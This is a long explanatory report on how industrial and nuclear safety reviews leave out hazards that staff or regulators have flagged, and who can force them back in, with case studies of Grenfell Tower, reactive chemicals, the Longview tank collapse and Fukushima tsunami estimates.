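# How safety reviews exclude hazards that regulators or staff have flagged, and who can force them back in

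## What a safety review is and where a hazard can leave it

A safety review is a formal assessment of whether a system is safe enough to build, run or release. Reactors, aircraft and chemical plants go through one, and AI developers now write risk reports on their own models. A hazard is anything that could cause serious harm, such as a flood, a faulty sensor or a misused model. Reviewers examine a limited set of hazards. The scope of the review is that set, together with the systems, conditions and dates the reviewers commit to covering.

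Some hazards are left out of a review because nobody thought of them. Others are left out, or included and later dropped, after a regulator, an employee or an outsider has reported them to the people responsible. This report calls these flagged hazards. Ignorance doesn't explain their exclusion, because one person had the information and another decided what to do with it.

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to open a chemical plant beside a river. One of its engineers finds an old silt line on the wall of a disused mill next door, a metre above the level where the plant's emergency cooling pumps will stand. She tells her manager that a flood could submerge the pumps.

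### From scope to approval

The operator, the company that will run the plant, sets the review's scope. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a nuclear operator to state which facilities and activities the review covers, where its boundaries are, and which assumptions or time limits apply (*Safety cases*, a 2026 guide for inspectors). For American chemical plants, the law sets part of the boundary. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a federal rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), applies only above certain quantities, such as 10,000 pounds of flammable gas in one place.

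Next, a team lists the hazards. Under the American rule, the employer picks the team, which must include at least one employee with experience of that process and one person who knows the method of analysis. The team has to consider earlier incidents that could have turned catastrophic, the siting of the plant, human factors, and what happens when the controls fail. The team works largely from documents the employer has compiled.

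The team then screens the hazards, dropping those it judges too unlikely or too mild to deserve detailed work, and analyses the rest. Contractors often do much of this. ONR accepts that, provided the operator sets the scope of the contractor's work and has the technical ability to understand and act on the result. The guide's appendix on the loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, with 14 service personnel aboard, explains the concern about using contractors. Charles Haddon-Cave, who chaired the independent inquiry, criticised owners who routinely handed their safety paperwork to outside consultants, some of whom might never have seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. He also found that paperwork produced only for compliance tended to contain the conclusions the customer wanted.

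For each hazard or recommendation, someone then records a disposition: fixed, accepted, deferred or still open. Management makes this decision and the team only advises, which affects even how recommendations are worded. In *Regulatory Requirements for PHA Recommendations* (2018), the process safety consultancy Primatech tells teams to write "Consider installing a relief valve" rather than "Install a relief valve". One of its reasons is that if management rejects a firmly worded recommendation and an accident follows, a court may take the wording as evidence of negligence. Better reasons include the chance that a hasty fix causes trouble elsewhere in the plant. But a manager who reads the softer wording may see a milder warning than the team intended.

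Approval varies most from industry to industry. A nuclear regulator assesses the operator's submission and decides whether the project may go ahead. Under the American chemical rule, no regulator approves a new plant before start-up. The employer does its own pre-startup review to confirm that the plant has had a hazard analysis and that the recommendations have been resolved or implemented. Inspectors may come later, or not for years. Oregon OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, says in its *National Emphasis Program (NEP)* directive (1993, last revised 2018) that it can make only a limited number of these inspections each year.

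The operator pays for nearly all of this, often including the regulator's time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover about $818.8 million of its $971.5 million budget for 2026 from applicants and licence holders, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The annual fee is $5.554 million for each operating power reactor, and staff time on a specific application costs $337 an hour, or $154 for developers of advanced reactors. The same document introduces fixed caps on the fees for reviews that end in a final safety evaluation. It also lists a reduction in research on external hazards, which include floods.

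Congress sets the NRC's budget, so an operator cannot punish the agency for an unwelcome finding by withholding its fee. A consultant chosen by the operator lacks that protection, because the operator may not hire the consultant again.

### The main forms of review

**Process hazard analysis.** A team meets to go through a plant part by part. The best-known version is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The team uses piping diagrams to divide the process into short sections. For each section, it combines a property such as flow, pressure or temperature with a guide word (no, more, less, reverse). For "no flow" in a cooling line, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and which safeguards exist, and a scribe records the answers in a worksheet. The method is thorough about anything on the diagrams. Rivers are not on them, so a flood comes up only if somebody suggests it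 as a cause or the team treats siting as a separate question. The session also doesn't have to produce solutions. Primatech notes that its historical purpose was to find problems, and that a second team has often worked out what to do about them.

**Probabilistic risk assessment.** Here analysts try to put numbers on accidents. The usual definition of risk, which the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* takes from Kaplan and Garrick's work of 1981, is a list of triplets:

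R = {(S₁, L₁, X₁), (S₂, L₂, X₂), …}

Each S is a scenario (what can go wrong), each L its likelihood and each X its consequences. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* adds the question of how confident the analysts are in their answers across the whole list.

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the procedure. Analysts choose an outcome to prevent, usually damage to the reactor core, and list the initiating events that could lead to it. They draw an event tree, which traces how the plant responds to each initiating event, and fault trees, which show the combinations of broken parts that would disable a system. Then they multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each failure along a path, and add up the results for all the paths that lead to the outcome. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and each of two backup pumps fails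 once in 100 demands. If the pumps fail independently, the pipe breaks and both pumps fail once in 1,000 × 100 × 100 years, or once in 10 million years.

This calculation doesn't account for a flood that disables the main cooling and both pumps together. If such a flood comes once in 1,000 years, the plant loses its cooling 10,000 times as often as the calculation suggested. Analysts know about such shared causes and look for them specifically. But an initiating event left off the list adds nothing to the total, and the total looks just as precise without it. The uncertainty is also relatively small for the frequency of core damage (Level 1), larger for the amount of radioactive material that escapes (Level 2), and largest for the harm to health and property (Level 3).

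A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The operator makes claims, for instance that the fuel will keep its radioactive contents sealed in during normal running and foreseeable faults. It supports each claim with reasoning, and the reasoning with test results, calculations or operating records. ONR leaves the format open but expects the operator to point out weaknesses in its own argument and state how it will deal with outstanding problems. This conflicts with the operator's aim of showing that the plant is safe. Haddon-Cave called some safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies because their writers had argued for safety without asking why a hazard might make the aircraft unsafe.

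The **design basis** is the set of events, with their sizes, that a plant must be built to withstand. If it includes a river level of six metres, for example, engineers show that the walls and pumps can cope with that level, with some margin. The result is a yes or no, which is easy to check, but it gives no information about whether the plant could withstand seven metres. A design basis can therefore include flooding but set the river level too low. The University of Idaho describes older American nuclear requirements of this fixed kind as based mainly on experience, test results and expert judgement, with probabilistic analysis later adding estimates of how likely each event is.

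These forms overlap in practice, and the safety case for a reactor may draw on all the others.

### Four ways to lose a flood

The engineer's report can fail at four points, and at each of them the people involved may be acting in good faith.

The hazard can fall **outside the boundary** of the review. The embankment may belong to a water authority, while the review covers only what is inside the plant's fence. Or the flood may threaten storage tanks that the law leaves out. The American rule exempts flammable liquids in atmospheric tanks if they stay below their boiling point without refrigeration. The review can then exclude the flood without anyone disputing the silt line, because the hazard is someone else's responsibility. Whoever is responsible may not be conducting a review.

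The team can accept that floods belong in the review and then **screen them out as unlikely** because their estimated frequency is below a cut-off. The team then never does the detailed analysis, which might have shown that the water would reach both pumps.

The hazard can remain in the review after screening but be **rated too low or left open**. The team may assume that the pumps serve only production, score the flood as equipment damage, and rank it below forty other items. Or it may rate the flood correctly but enter "further study" without a date. ONR expects an operator to settle unresolved issues before moving to the next stage of a project, or to justify going ahead and supply a plan for resolving them. The American rule requires the employer to write a schedule and finish "as soon as possible". An open entry is hard for outsiders to challenge because, on paper, the company is dealing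 with the hazard.

Finally, managers can have the report **rejected for lack of proof**. They correctly point out that a mark on a wall is not a hydrological study. But the engineer has no budget for a study, and the people who have the budget see no reason to commission one until she proves her point.

### When leaving a hazard out is defensible

Every review has to leave something out. Ten components that can each work or fail give 1,024 combinations, even without external conditions such as weather, and at some point examining remote hazards takes time away from serious ones. Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases that gave trivial hazards the same treatment as catastrophic ones, so that readers could not see which mattered. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced that a single shorter guide would replace two older ones, partly to keep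 inspectors' attention in proportion to the risk.

So an exclusion alone proves little about whether the review was right to leave the hazard out. A defensible exclusion has a stated reason, a named person who made the decision, and a condition that would reopen it. If any is missing, nobody can later check whether the decision was sound when it was made or whether it still is.

American workplace regulators have spelled out what counts as a reason. Oregon OSHA lets an employer turn down a recommendation from an accident investigation team only in writing, on adequate evidence, and on at least one of four grounds:

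- the analysis behind the recommendation contains material factual errors;
- the recommendation is not necessary to protect the health and safety of the employer's own staff or its contractors' staff;
- another measure would give enough protection;
- the recommendation is infeasible.

The employer must also tell the team. Primatech quotes guidance from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that applied the same test to hazard analysis. A newer federal directive has cancelled that guidance, as the North Carolina Department of Labor's *CPL 02-01-065* (2024) records.

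Under this test, the company could refuse to build a higher wall by showing that the engineer had misread her levels or that raising the pumps would work as well. Having seen no proof of a flood would not be a ground for refusing, because whoever wants to decline must produce the evidence.

The ground about protecting staff leaves a gap in the test, though. If a flood would carry chemicals into the town downstream after the workers had left, an employer could argue that a flood wall would not protect its own staff. Harm to neighbours falls under the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose 2024 rule emphasised that plants must evaluate natural hazards, including any power loss they cause. The rule also made companies report why they had declined recommendations about natural hazards, power loss and siting. In February 2026 the agency proposed to drop this reporting duty, according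 to the law firm Williams Mullen. The proposal would also remove the requirement that companies set up a way for employees to report unaddressed hazards directly to the EPA, according to the law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026). The agency considers that requirement redundant. The proposal was not yet final in August. A final rule was expected before the end of the year, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

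The American test is weaker on naming a decision-maker, since it binds "the employer" and no individual. ONR wants competent people who are directly responsible for safety to hold authority over a safety case, with a formal handover when those people change, although the legal duty stays with the company.

Both systems rely heavily on scheduled reviews. American chemical plants must revalidate their hazard analyses at least every five years, and British nuclear operators normally review their safety cases every ten, though they may do so earlier if standards or operating experience change. A date alone is a poor trigger for reviewing a flood hazard, because a record river level in the second year should reopen the question immediately. That will happen more reliably if the original decision specifies a river gauge and the water level that would trigger a review.

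### Who can put a hazard back

People outside the decision can influence it through four distinct powers, and much depends on which of them a person or body holds.

The engineer and the hazard analysis team can only advise. Management must respond to the team, but it may reject the team's advice.

ONR has the **power to demand analysis**. It can direct a nuclear operator to carry out a periodic safety review under a standard condition of the operator's licence. The operator must do the review, but may conclude that nothing needs to change.

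A regulator with the **power to demand a change** can require a higher wall or a relocated pump. An OSHA citation, for example, requires the employer to correct the violation, and Oregon's inspectors check the evidence of correction that the employer filed after earlier citations. But a citation requires a broken rule, so it can't force an employer to fix a hazard that no rule covers.

The **power to stop operation** can mean withholding permission or shutting a plant that is already running. ONR can set hold points at particular stages of a project. OSHA must ask a federal court to close a dangerous operation, and Open Casebook's *OSHA Enforcement* stresses that the agency decides whether to seek such an order.

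A regulator that holds formal powers may not use them. ONR tells its inspectors that they should be able to avoid formal powers when an operator is open about its shortfalls and proposes measures to correct them. That works well if the operator agrees that the flood is a shortfall. If it doesn't, the remedy depends on the stage at which the hazard was excluded. If the flood was outside the review's boundary, or managers rejected it for lack of proof, the engineer needs someone who can demand analysis. If everyone accepts the rating and the entry has stayed open for three years, more analysis may only prolong the delay, and the engineer needs someone who can demand a change.

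## Hazards outside the legal or technical boundary

A propane terminal at Ferndale, Washington, can handle roughly 72,000 barrels a day. That puts it in the same capacity range as a refinery, according to an engineer named Hiester in The Islands' Sounder's *Engineer says root problem behind Ferndale propane tank isn't the tank* (2026). Washington's safety rule for refineries requires operators to evaluate inherently safer designs. The rule doesn't apply to the terminal because it isn't a refinery, regardless of how the risks of the two kinds of site compare.

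Quantity thresholds and divisions of work between agencies can also exclude a hazard from a safety review before anyone estimates how likely or severe an accident would be.

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire started in a fourth-floor kitchen of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London. Once it broke out of the flat, it spread up the outside of the building to the roof in about 20 minutes. Seventy-two people died. During a refurbishment that ended in 2016, contractors had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily.

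The Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005 required whoever controlled a building in England to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the fire risks to the people in it. It exempted private homes, so in a block of flats it covered common parts such as stairs and corridors but not the flats themselves. An outside wall usually belongs to the landlord, but it encloses private flats and residents don't share it the way they share a staircase, so people could read the Order as either covering it or leaving it out.

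Guidance at the time did little to encourage assessors to examine the façade. The Local Government Association's guide to fire safety in purpose-built flats (2011) described four types of assessment, which differed in whether the assessor entered flats as well as common parts and whether anyone opened up the construction to look inside. None of the four was defined by whether it covered the façade.

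In August 2016 a faulty tumble dryer started a fire in a flat in Shepherd's Court, a tower block in the neighbouring borough, and flames spread up the outside over several floors. Nobody died. The London Fire Brigade had the external panels examined and learned that they contained polystyrene foam and plywood behind a thin metal sheet. In spring 2017 it wrote to every London council to warn that the panels had probably helped the fire to spread, and urged councils to consider the same danger in their own buildings' risk assessments.

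A public body with the power to enforce the Order had flagged the hazard in writing to the council that owned Grenfell Tower. The letter was advice and didn't require a new assessment of any particular building. The latest assessment of Grenfell dated from June 2016, two months before the Shepherd's Court fire, and nobody replaced it in the weeks between the letter and the Grenfell fire.

Carl Stokes, a self-employed assessor, had carried out that assessment for the tenant management organisation that ran the council's housing. He concentrated on the inside of the building, such as escape routes and fire doors, and never established what the new panels were made of. The council's building control department was responsible for checking that the refurbishment met building regulations, but failed to do so properly. As a result, neither review properly checked the wall, and the people running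 each could assume that the other had dealt with it.

Sir Martin Moore-Bick's public inquiry gives reasons to doubt that a clearer law would have saved the building. A duty to assess the wall would have forced someone to ask about it, but would not have guaranteed a correct answer. The inquiry's final report (2024) found that Stokes had misrepresented his experience and invented some of his qualifications, and that the management organisation had let him gradually become the assessor for its whole estate without a formal selection. Manufacturers had misled their customers about how their products behaved in fire, so even a competent assessor who asked for test results might have been falsely reassured. The inquiry also traced the disaster to decades of failure by central government and the construction industry to look carefully at combustible walls on tall buildings. It concluded that by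 2016 the responsible department knew of the danger and had not acted.

Parliament has since created that duty. The Fire Safety Act 2021 amended the 2005 Order to cover the structure, external walls and common parts of any building with two or more homes, and the doors between its flats and common parts. The external walls include windows, balconies and anything else fixed to the outside. The change took effect in England in May 2022. Since January 2023, further regulations have required those responsible for high-rise blocks to give their fire service details of the external walls' design and materials.

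### Reactive chemicals

The federal process safety rule for American chemical plants had a far clearer boundary than the one at Grenfell, but it still left out a large class of accidents. The rule covers flammable material and a list of named chemicals. When OSHA issued the rule in 1992, it chose the reactive substances for that list using ratings from the National Fire Protection Association, a standards body. The ratings run from 0 to 4 and help firefighters judge how unstable a substance is. OSHA included substances rated 3 or 4, which make up 38 of the 137 chemicals on the list.

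A rating of this kind describes a substance, but the danger often comes from a process. Two chemicals that are stable in their drums may react violently when a worker mixes them, or when a pump fails and the mixture overheats. In 1995 an explosion at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New, Jersey, killed five workers during blending of a batch containing aluminium powder and sodium hydrosulfite. Both react with water, and neither was on OSHA's list. Labour unions petitioned OSHA to extend the rule. The agency put the idea on its regulatory agenda but removed it in December 2001, citing limited resources and other priorities.

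The US Chemical Safety Board is a federal body that investigates chemical accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. For *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), its staff searched some 40 sources, including government and industry databases, for sudden events in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001 in which an uncontrolled reaction caused serious harm or could have done so. They found 167 incidents, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people, or about five deaths a year.

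More than half of the 167 incidents involved chemicals outside OSHA's rule, and about 60% involved chemicals outside the EPA's parallel rule on accidental releases. The fire ratings were an even poorer guide. Only about a tenth of the incidents involved substances rated 3 or 4, while around 60% involved substances rated 0 or not rated. The technical literature had already described the hazard in about nine cases out of ten, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem.

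The Board had no count of how many plants handled listed and unlisted chemicals, so its study doesn't show that unlisted ones are more dangerous. Many of the incidents happened before 1992, when the rule did not yet exist. The Board's percentages measure the share of incidents that lay outside the list, which is the right measure for judging where to draw a boundary, but they don't show how many incidents a wider rule would have prevented. The Board's total is probably too low because it relied on what others had recorded.

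The Board recommended that OSHA extend the rule to hazards arising from combinations of chemicals and from process conditions, and that the EPA make a matching change. OSHA chose voluntary measures instead, including a partnership with industry groups to spread guidance, and the Board classed its response as unacceptable. OSHA raised the question again in a 2013 request for information and at a 2022 public meeting, where it listed wider coverage of reactive hazards among possible changes, but it has not amended the rule. The EPA still selects which substances to cover by their toxicity or flammability. New Jersey went further than both agencies in 2003 by extending its accident prevention programme to named reactive substances and to mixtures containing certain reactive chemical groups.

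### The Longview tank

On 26 May 2026 a storage tank burst at the Nippon Dynawave Packaging pulp and paper mill in Longview, Washington. It released about 900,000 gallons of white liquor at around 200°F, a caustic solution that mills use to break down wood chips. Eleven employees died, most of them in maintenance shops where they were waiting for their morning meetings.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Tank Failure at Nippon Dynawave Packaging Company* (2026) describes G Tank, which a previous owner, Weyerhaeuser, built in 1987 in a courtyard surrounded by workshops and offices. A former Weyerhaeuser engineer told investigators that the company chose the spot because it was available. The tank had no secondary containment to catch a spill. In July 2025 a contractor for Nippon Dynawave measured the walls with ultrasound and found that the lower part had thinned below the minimum safe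 thickness. The contractor reported that the tank was "[n]ot fit for continued service" unless repaired, and warned of a high likelihood of failure. Inspections in October 2025 and February 2026 again found large areas that were too thin. Nippon Dynawave kept using the tank normally and did not repair the shell, inspect it from inside or lower the permitted liquid level.

The hazard was therefore no secret inside the company. But the contractor reported to the company, and no state inspector was due to come and ask for the results. Washington's agencies did inspect a great deal of other equipment, as Ford (2026), in *WA agencies lacked role inspecting failed chemical tank in Longview mill disaster*, and the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries (2026), usually called L&I, describe:

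| Equipment | Routine outside inspection |
| --- | --- |
| Underground storage tanks in Washington | Department of Ecology, at least every three years |
| Boilers and pressure vessels at the mill (303 items) | Certified inspectors, mainly from an insurer, generally every two years; more than 720 inspections in five years |
| Electrical work at the mill | 160 inspections in five years |
| Lifts and other conveyances at the mill | 59 inspections in five years |
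| Above-ground, unpressurised tanks such as G Tank | None; the owner is responsible |

Ecology inspects underground tanks because a leak can contaminate groundwater. Its permits for the mill covered air, water and hazardous waste, but not whether the tanks were structurally sound. Federal rules didn't fill the gap, because white liquor typically falls outside the OSHA and EPA thresholds for extra regulation, as Marissa Baker of the University of Washington explained in KIRO 7's *White liquor tanks that imploded at Longview plant not inspected*.

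State law covered the tank because it requires every employer to deal with recognised hazards. L&I's authority did not extend to inspecting the integrity of this type of tank, a spokesman said, according to KIRO 7's *Longview leaders react to no regulatory inspections of white liquor tanks*. But the agency applied the general duty after the collapse, as *Nippon Dynawave faces $10 million in state penalties* (2026) explains. It judged the company against API 653, an American Petroleum Institute standard that the mill cited in its own procedures. Under that standard, the owner of a tank whose wall is too thin must repair it, reduce the load on it or retire it. L&I found that the company had discussed its options and taken none, and issued 43 citations, one for each week the company kept the tank running after the first report. Violations concerning other tanks and the emergency response brought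 the total to 75 and the fine to $9.18 million, the largest in the agency's history.

The employer's duty thus applied to G Tank all along, but outsiders had no routine way to find out that the company was failing in that duty.

#### What the agencies had noted

State officials had recorded a fault on the tank that later collapsed, but they had not examined its walls, and the mill's permit gave them no reason to pursue the fault. In spring 2024 Ecology recorded a leaking valve on G Tank, which mill staff had first noticed in December 2023. The company planned to replace the valve during the next shutdown of the whole mill, but left G Tank in service throughout that shutdown. In November 2024 Ecology noted that the company had provided no update. It imposed no fine because the leak did not violate the mill's permit, KIRO 7 reported. Ramadan's *After tank implosion, WA expands scrutiny to other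 paper mills* reports that the valve helped to keep the tank from overpressurising, but Ramadan could not establish whether the company ever fixed it. Nobody has shown that the leak contributed to the collapse.

L&I had two investigations open at the mill, both about other equipment. On 6 May 2026 it also received a voicemail from a worker who was concerned about safety there but named no specific hazard. Records sent with the voicemail described a man's fall into a sinkhole full of hot pulp. An inspector with only this information would have had little reason to ask about G Tank.

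In the older of the two investigations, a worker complained in March 2026 that a broken valve handle on a tank of ammonia solution was exposing delivery drivers to toxic air and might let pressure build until the tank exploded. Nippon Dynawave replied that the solution was well below 44% ammonia, the minimum in Washington's process safety rule, and so was not a "highly hazardous chemical" under state law. The Spokesman-Review's *Before chemical spill, WA reviewed different Nippon tank that could explode* reports this from the case file, where the actual concentration is blacked out as a trade secret. Outsiders therefore can't check the company's claim, though L&I could.

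Even if correct, the argument addressed only part of the worker's concern. He had described a valve that would not close, and a solution below 44% can still escape through one. L&I's inspectors found repairs under way and no immediate danger. According to KIRO 7's *L&I* (2026), they also found that the mill had no formal inspection programme for the tank and could not produce the required records. In August the agency fined the company $2,890, since some rules applied to the tank even though it was under the threshold.

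Companies also draw their own boundaries. L&I's other investigation, into the fall through the sinkhole, ended in October with $77,800 in fines. One finding was that the mill had left its paper machine's pulp system out of a piping safety programme that should have included it, according to KLOG's *Second Safety Violation for Nippon Dynawave From Incident Before Tank Failure*.

#### What remains under investigation

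The thickness readings, the three inspection reports and the decision to keep the tank in service are established, but the physical cause of the failure is disputed. L&I concluded that the pressure of the liquid exceeded the strength of the thinned walls and that failure was inevitable. The company says nobody has yet established a root cause. It expects laboratory tests on the steel in early 2027 and no final answer before late spring or summer, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nippon Dynawave Details Probe into Fatal Longview Mill Incident* (2026). The company's point about the metallurgy is fair, but it doesn't explain why the company kept the tank full when its walls were below the minimum thickness.

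The reasons for that decision are less well documented. An internal email written 20 months before the collapse said the thinning walls needed repair but made the decision depend on budget and production, according to a Seattle Times report cited in Infobae's *Multan por más de USD 10 millones a Nippon Dynawave* (2026). The Chemical Safety Board is still examining why the tank stayed in service and whether regulations and industry guidance for paper mills were adequate. Its final report is due in spring 2027, and the state attorney general is running a separate criminal investigation, according to OPB's *Longview paper mill slapped with $10M in state fines* (2026).

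### The case for fixed boundaries

Legislators have good reasons for rarely writing a rule that covers every serious hazard, whatever its name or size, even though deaths on this scale make one appealing. A company has to know before it builds whether a rule applies. If inspectors decide case by case, two inspectors may make different demands of identical plants. Each addition to the list also costs money. The mill's boilers and pressure vessels alone took more than 720 inspections in five years.

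Senator Jeff Wilson, who represents Longview, plans a Pulping Liquors Safety Act that would let L&I inspect and certify chemical tanks at pulp and paper mills and would leave the detailed rules to the agency. The mill workers' union wants the statute itself to specify which tanks it covers and what an employer must do about an identified hazard, according to Sauters (2026), in *AWPPW Response to Jeff Wilson's Pulping Liquors Safety Act Proposal*. Defining the coverage in the statute would make it harder for a future agency to narrow it quietly.

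Grenfell supports this case more than it first seems to. The 2005 Order did not make clear whether it covered external walls, so owners had no certainty and residents had no protection. Parliament then defined the boundary explicitly. This was hard to put into practice because few assessors could judge external walls, and the government had to issue a tool to help owners decide which buildings to reassess first. That difficulty is a reason to phase in a duty by risk, but hardly a reason to leave it unclear whether the duty exists.

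The reactive chemicals rule uses a list of named chemicals, which is easy to apply but selects them by a property that had little to do with most of the accidents. Extending the rule to every dangerous combination would bring in a great many processes, and somebody would have to test mixtures to find out which ones qualified. New Jersey's use of chemical groups is a reasonable compromise, because a plant manager can still look up what is covered and the groups correspond more closely to the hazard.

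Equal treatment is the weakest justification for a threshold, because treating everyone on the same side of it alike is fair only if it measures something closely related to the danger. The state inspects a buried tank every three years but does not inspect one standing in a courtyard beside a locker room. That difference makes sense for protecting groundwater, but not for protecting the people in the locker room. Moore-Bick's inquiry made a similar criticism of England's newer building safety regime, which identifies higher-risk buildings largely by height. It called a definition based on height alone essentially arbitrary and said the likely presence of vulnerable people was more relevant.

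Nippon Dynawave had already paid for three inspections at Longview, and they had found the problem. A duty to send L&I any finding of "not fit for continued service" would have cost very little by comparison. It might not have been enough, because the agency would still have had to read the report and act on it, and the ammonia complaint took from March to August to resolve. But the warning was plain, and 43 weeks was a long time to act on it.

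Wilson's bill would address the delay with fines of up to $5,000 a day, according to Goldstein-Street's *Longview senator plans bill to address fatal WA tank implosion*. Over 43 weeks, the maximum would be about $1.5 million, far less than L&I's eventual penalty. But an agency that knew about the walls could have begun imposing the fines in August 2025, while the tank was still standing. The bill would also create its own boundary, because it would not cover an identical caustic tank at another kind of factory. L&I has planned a statewide enforcement effort on large chemical tanks, announced in *Labor & Industries opens inspections at Washington's two other kraft paper mills* (2026), but at those other factories it would still have to rely on the general duty that already applied at Longview.

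## Hazards screened out as too unlikely

A review team can also screen out a hazard that falls inside the review's boundary because its estimated frequency is below a cut-off. The team makes this decision early, when the estimate is crudest, and has little reason to improve the estimate once the hazard is off the list.

### Adding up what was dropped

Suppose the cut-off is one in a million per year, and the team drops 200 hazards that sit just below it. Each is negligible alone. If they are separate hazards, their frequencies add up:

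200 × 0.000001 = 0.0002 per year

That is 2 in 10,000 per year, or one accident in 5,000 years. Over a 40-year working life, the plant has about a 0.8% chance of an accident from a cause that its review never analysed. A country with fifty such plants should expect such an accident about once a century.

The sum is an upper limit, because some hazards may be far below the cut-off. If the 200 hazards average a tenth of the cut-off, the total falls to 2 in 100,000 per year. That would still be too high for an operator that has promised to keep serious accidents rarer than one in 100,000 years, even before counting the hazards it did analyse. A team that keeps no record of its rough estimates can't work out which total applies.

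Whether a hazard is screened out also depends on how finely the team divides its list. A flood with a frequency of five in a million is too frequent to screen out, so it gets a proper analysis. If the team lists it as ten floods, one for each stream and season, at half in a million each, all ten are screened out. This can happen unintentionally when a team makes a more detailed list. A second limit, on the total frequency of everything screened out, would deal with both problems, but the team would have to record a frequency for each discarded hazard.

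### Failures that share a cause

Many of the low frequencies in a review come from multiplying the chances of separate failures. In the earlier example of a cooling pipe and two backup pumps, multiplying gave one accident in 10 million years. That is a tenth of the cut-off, so a team would drop the scenario. But a flood that disabled all the cooling once in 1,000 years would put the true frequency at 1,000 times the cut-off. Every number in the original calculation may have been right, but multiplying them was a mistake because it treated the failures as independent.

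Hazard analysis teams can make the same mistake without any arithmetic. They call a scenario that needs two failures at the same time "double jeopardy" and often set it aside as not credible. They have practical reasons for this, since a plant with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs of them to consider, and two unrelated breakdowns rarely happen in the same hour.

Screening out double failures as too unlikely works only if the failures are unrelated and somebody would notice the first one quickly. A flood can cause both failures at once, and a hidden fault can go unnoticed until the next test. If a standby generator breaks once in ten years and staff test it once a year, it will stay broken for six months on average before anyone finds out, so it will be unavailable about 5% of the time. During that time, a power cut alone would leave the site without power, even though the worksheet lists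 this as requiring two failures. Monthly tests would reduce the time the generator is unavailable to about 0.4%.

### When the estimate itself is wrong

A careful reviewer could find those errors in the worksheet. It is harder to find a flaw in the theory behind the estimate, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out what that possibility does to very small probabilities. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the condition that the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

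P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The expert's calculation gives only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the argument holds. P(not A) is the chance that the argument fails because of a flaw in the theory, a poor model of the problem or an error in the calculation. P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if the argument fails.

Suppose that one in 1,000 arguments of a certain type is wrong, and that when the argument is wrong, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is wrong and the disaster happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, whatever probability the expert calculates.

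| Expert's estimate | Probability after allowing for a flawed argument |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |

For the fairly likely disaster in the top row, the correction makes no difference. When the expert's estimate is one in a billion, it accounts for only about a thousandth of the total, so refining the calculation to one in a trillion changes the total by almost nothing. The true probability may also be lower than the estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion.

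Ord and his co-authors used safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies their point to the physicist Michelangelo Mangano's remark about probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that any human argument contains a mistake is dozens of orders of magnitude larger. A regulator can learn little from such a figure except that the physicist is confident in the argument.

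One objection is that nobody knows P(X|not A). A flawed proof that a bridge will stand is no evidence that it will fall, and a determined critic could choose numbers that make any project look alarming. The objection is fair, and the formula is a poor tool for producing a final figure. It is more useful for deciding where to spend effort. In the example, adding more decimal places to the first argument would achieve nothing, but a second, independent and equally reliable argument for the same conclusion would bring the total down to about two in a billion.

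The same reasoning applies to the 200 dropped hazards. If two of the estimates come from a bad model and each hazard's true frequency is 1 in 1,000 per year, those two hazards together add 2 in 1,000 per year, which is ten times the ceiling for the whole list.

### Fukushima Daiichi before the tsunami

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) assumed a maximum tsunami of 3.1 metres when it obtained licences for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant between 1966 and 1972. That was the height that the tsunami from the 1960 Chile earthquake had reached at a port 40 km to the south. According to TEPCO, Japan had no guideline for tsunamis at the time. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunami heights, and TEPCO used it to raise its figure to 5.7 metres and later to 6.1.

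The method relied on historical tsunamis with fairly reliable traces and omitted prehistoric ones that had left no records. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) points out that the society did not state the method's limits. TEPCO sent its results to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which made no particular comment.

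TEPCO's calculation assumed that no major tsunami earthquake would occur off the coast of Fukushima Prefecture. But in July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench between Sanriku and Boso, including off Fukushima, and cause a tsunami.

TEPCO now had a reason to doubt A in the formula. Even someone sceptical of the assessment had grounds to look further. For example, a sceptical manager might give the assessment a one in ten chance of being right, and think that if it is right, a wave will overtop the site once in 1,000 years. These invented numbers give a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, 100 times the cut-off used above.

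In September 2006 the government revised its guide to earthquake-resistant design, and NISA asked every operator to check its existing plants against the new version. Operators had to consider any tsunami that could reasonably be expected during a plant's life, even at a very low probability. The subcommittee that had worked on the revision for five years included no tsunami specialist.

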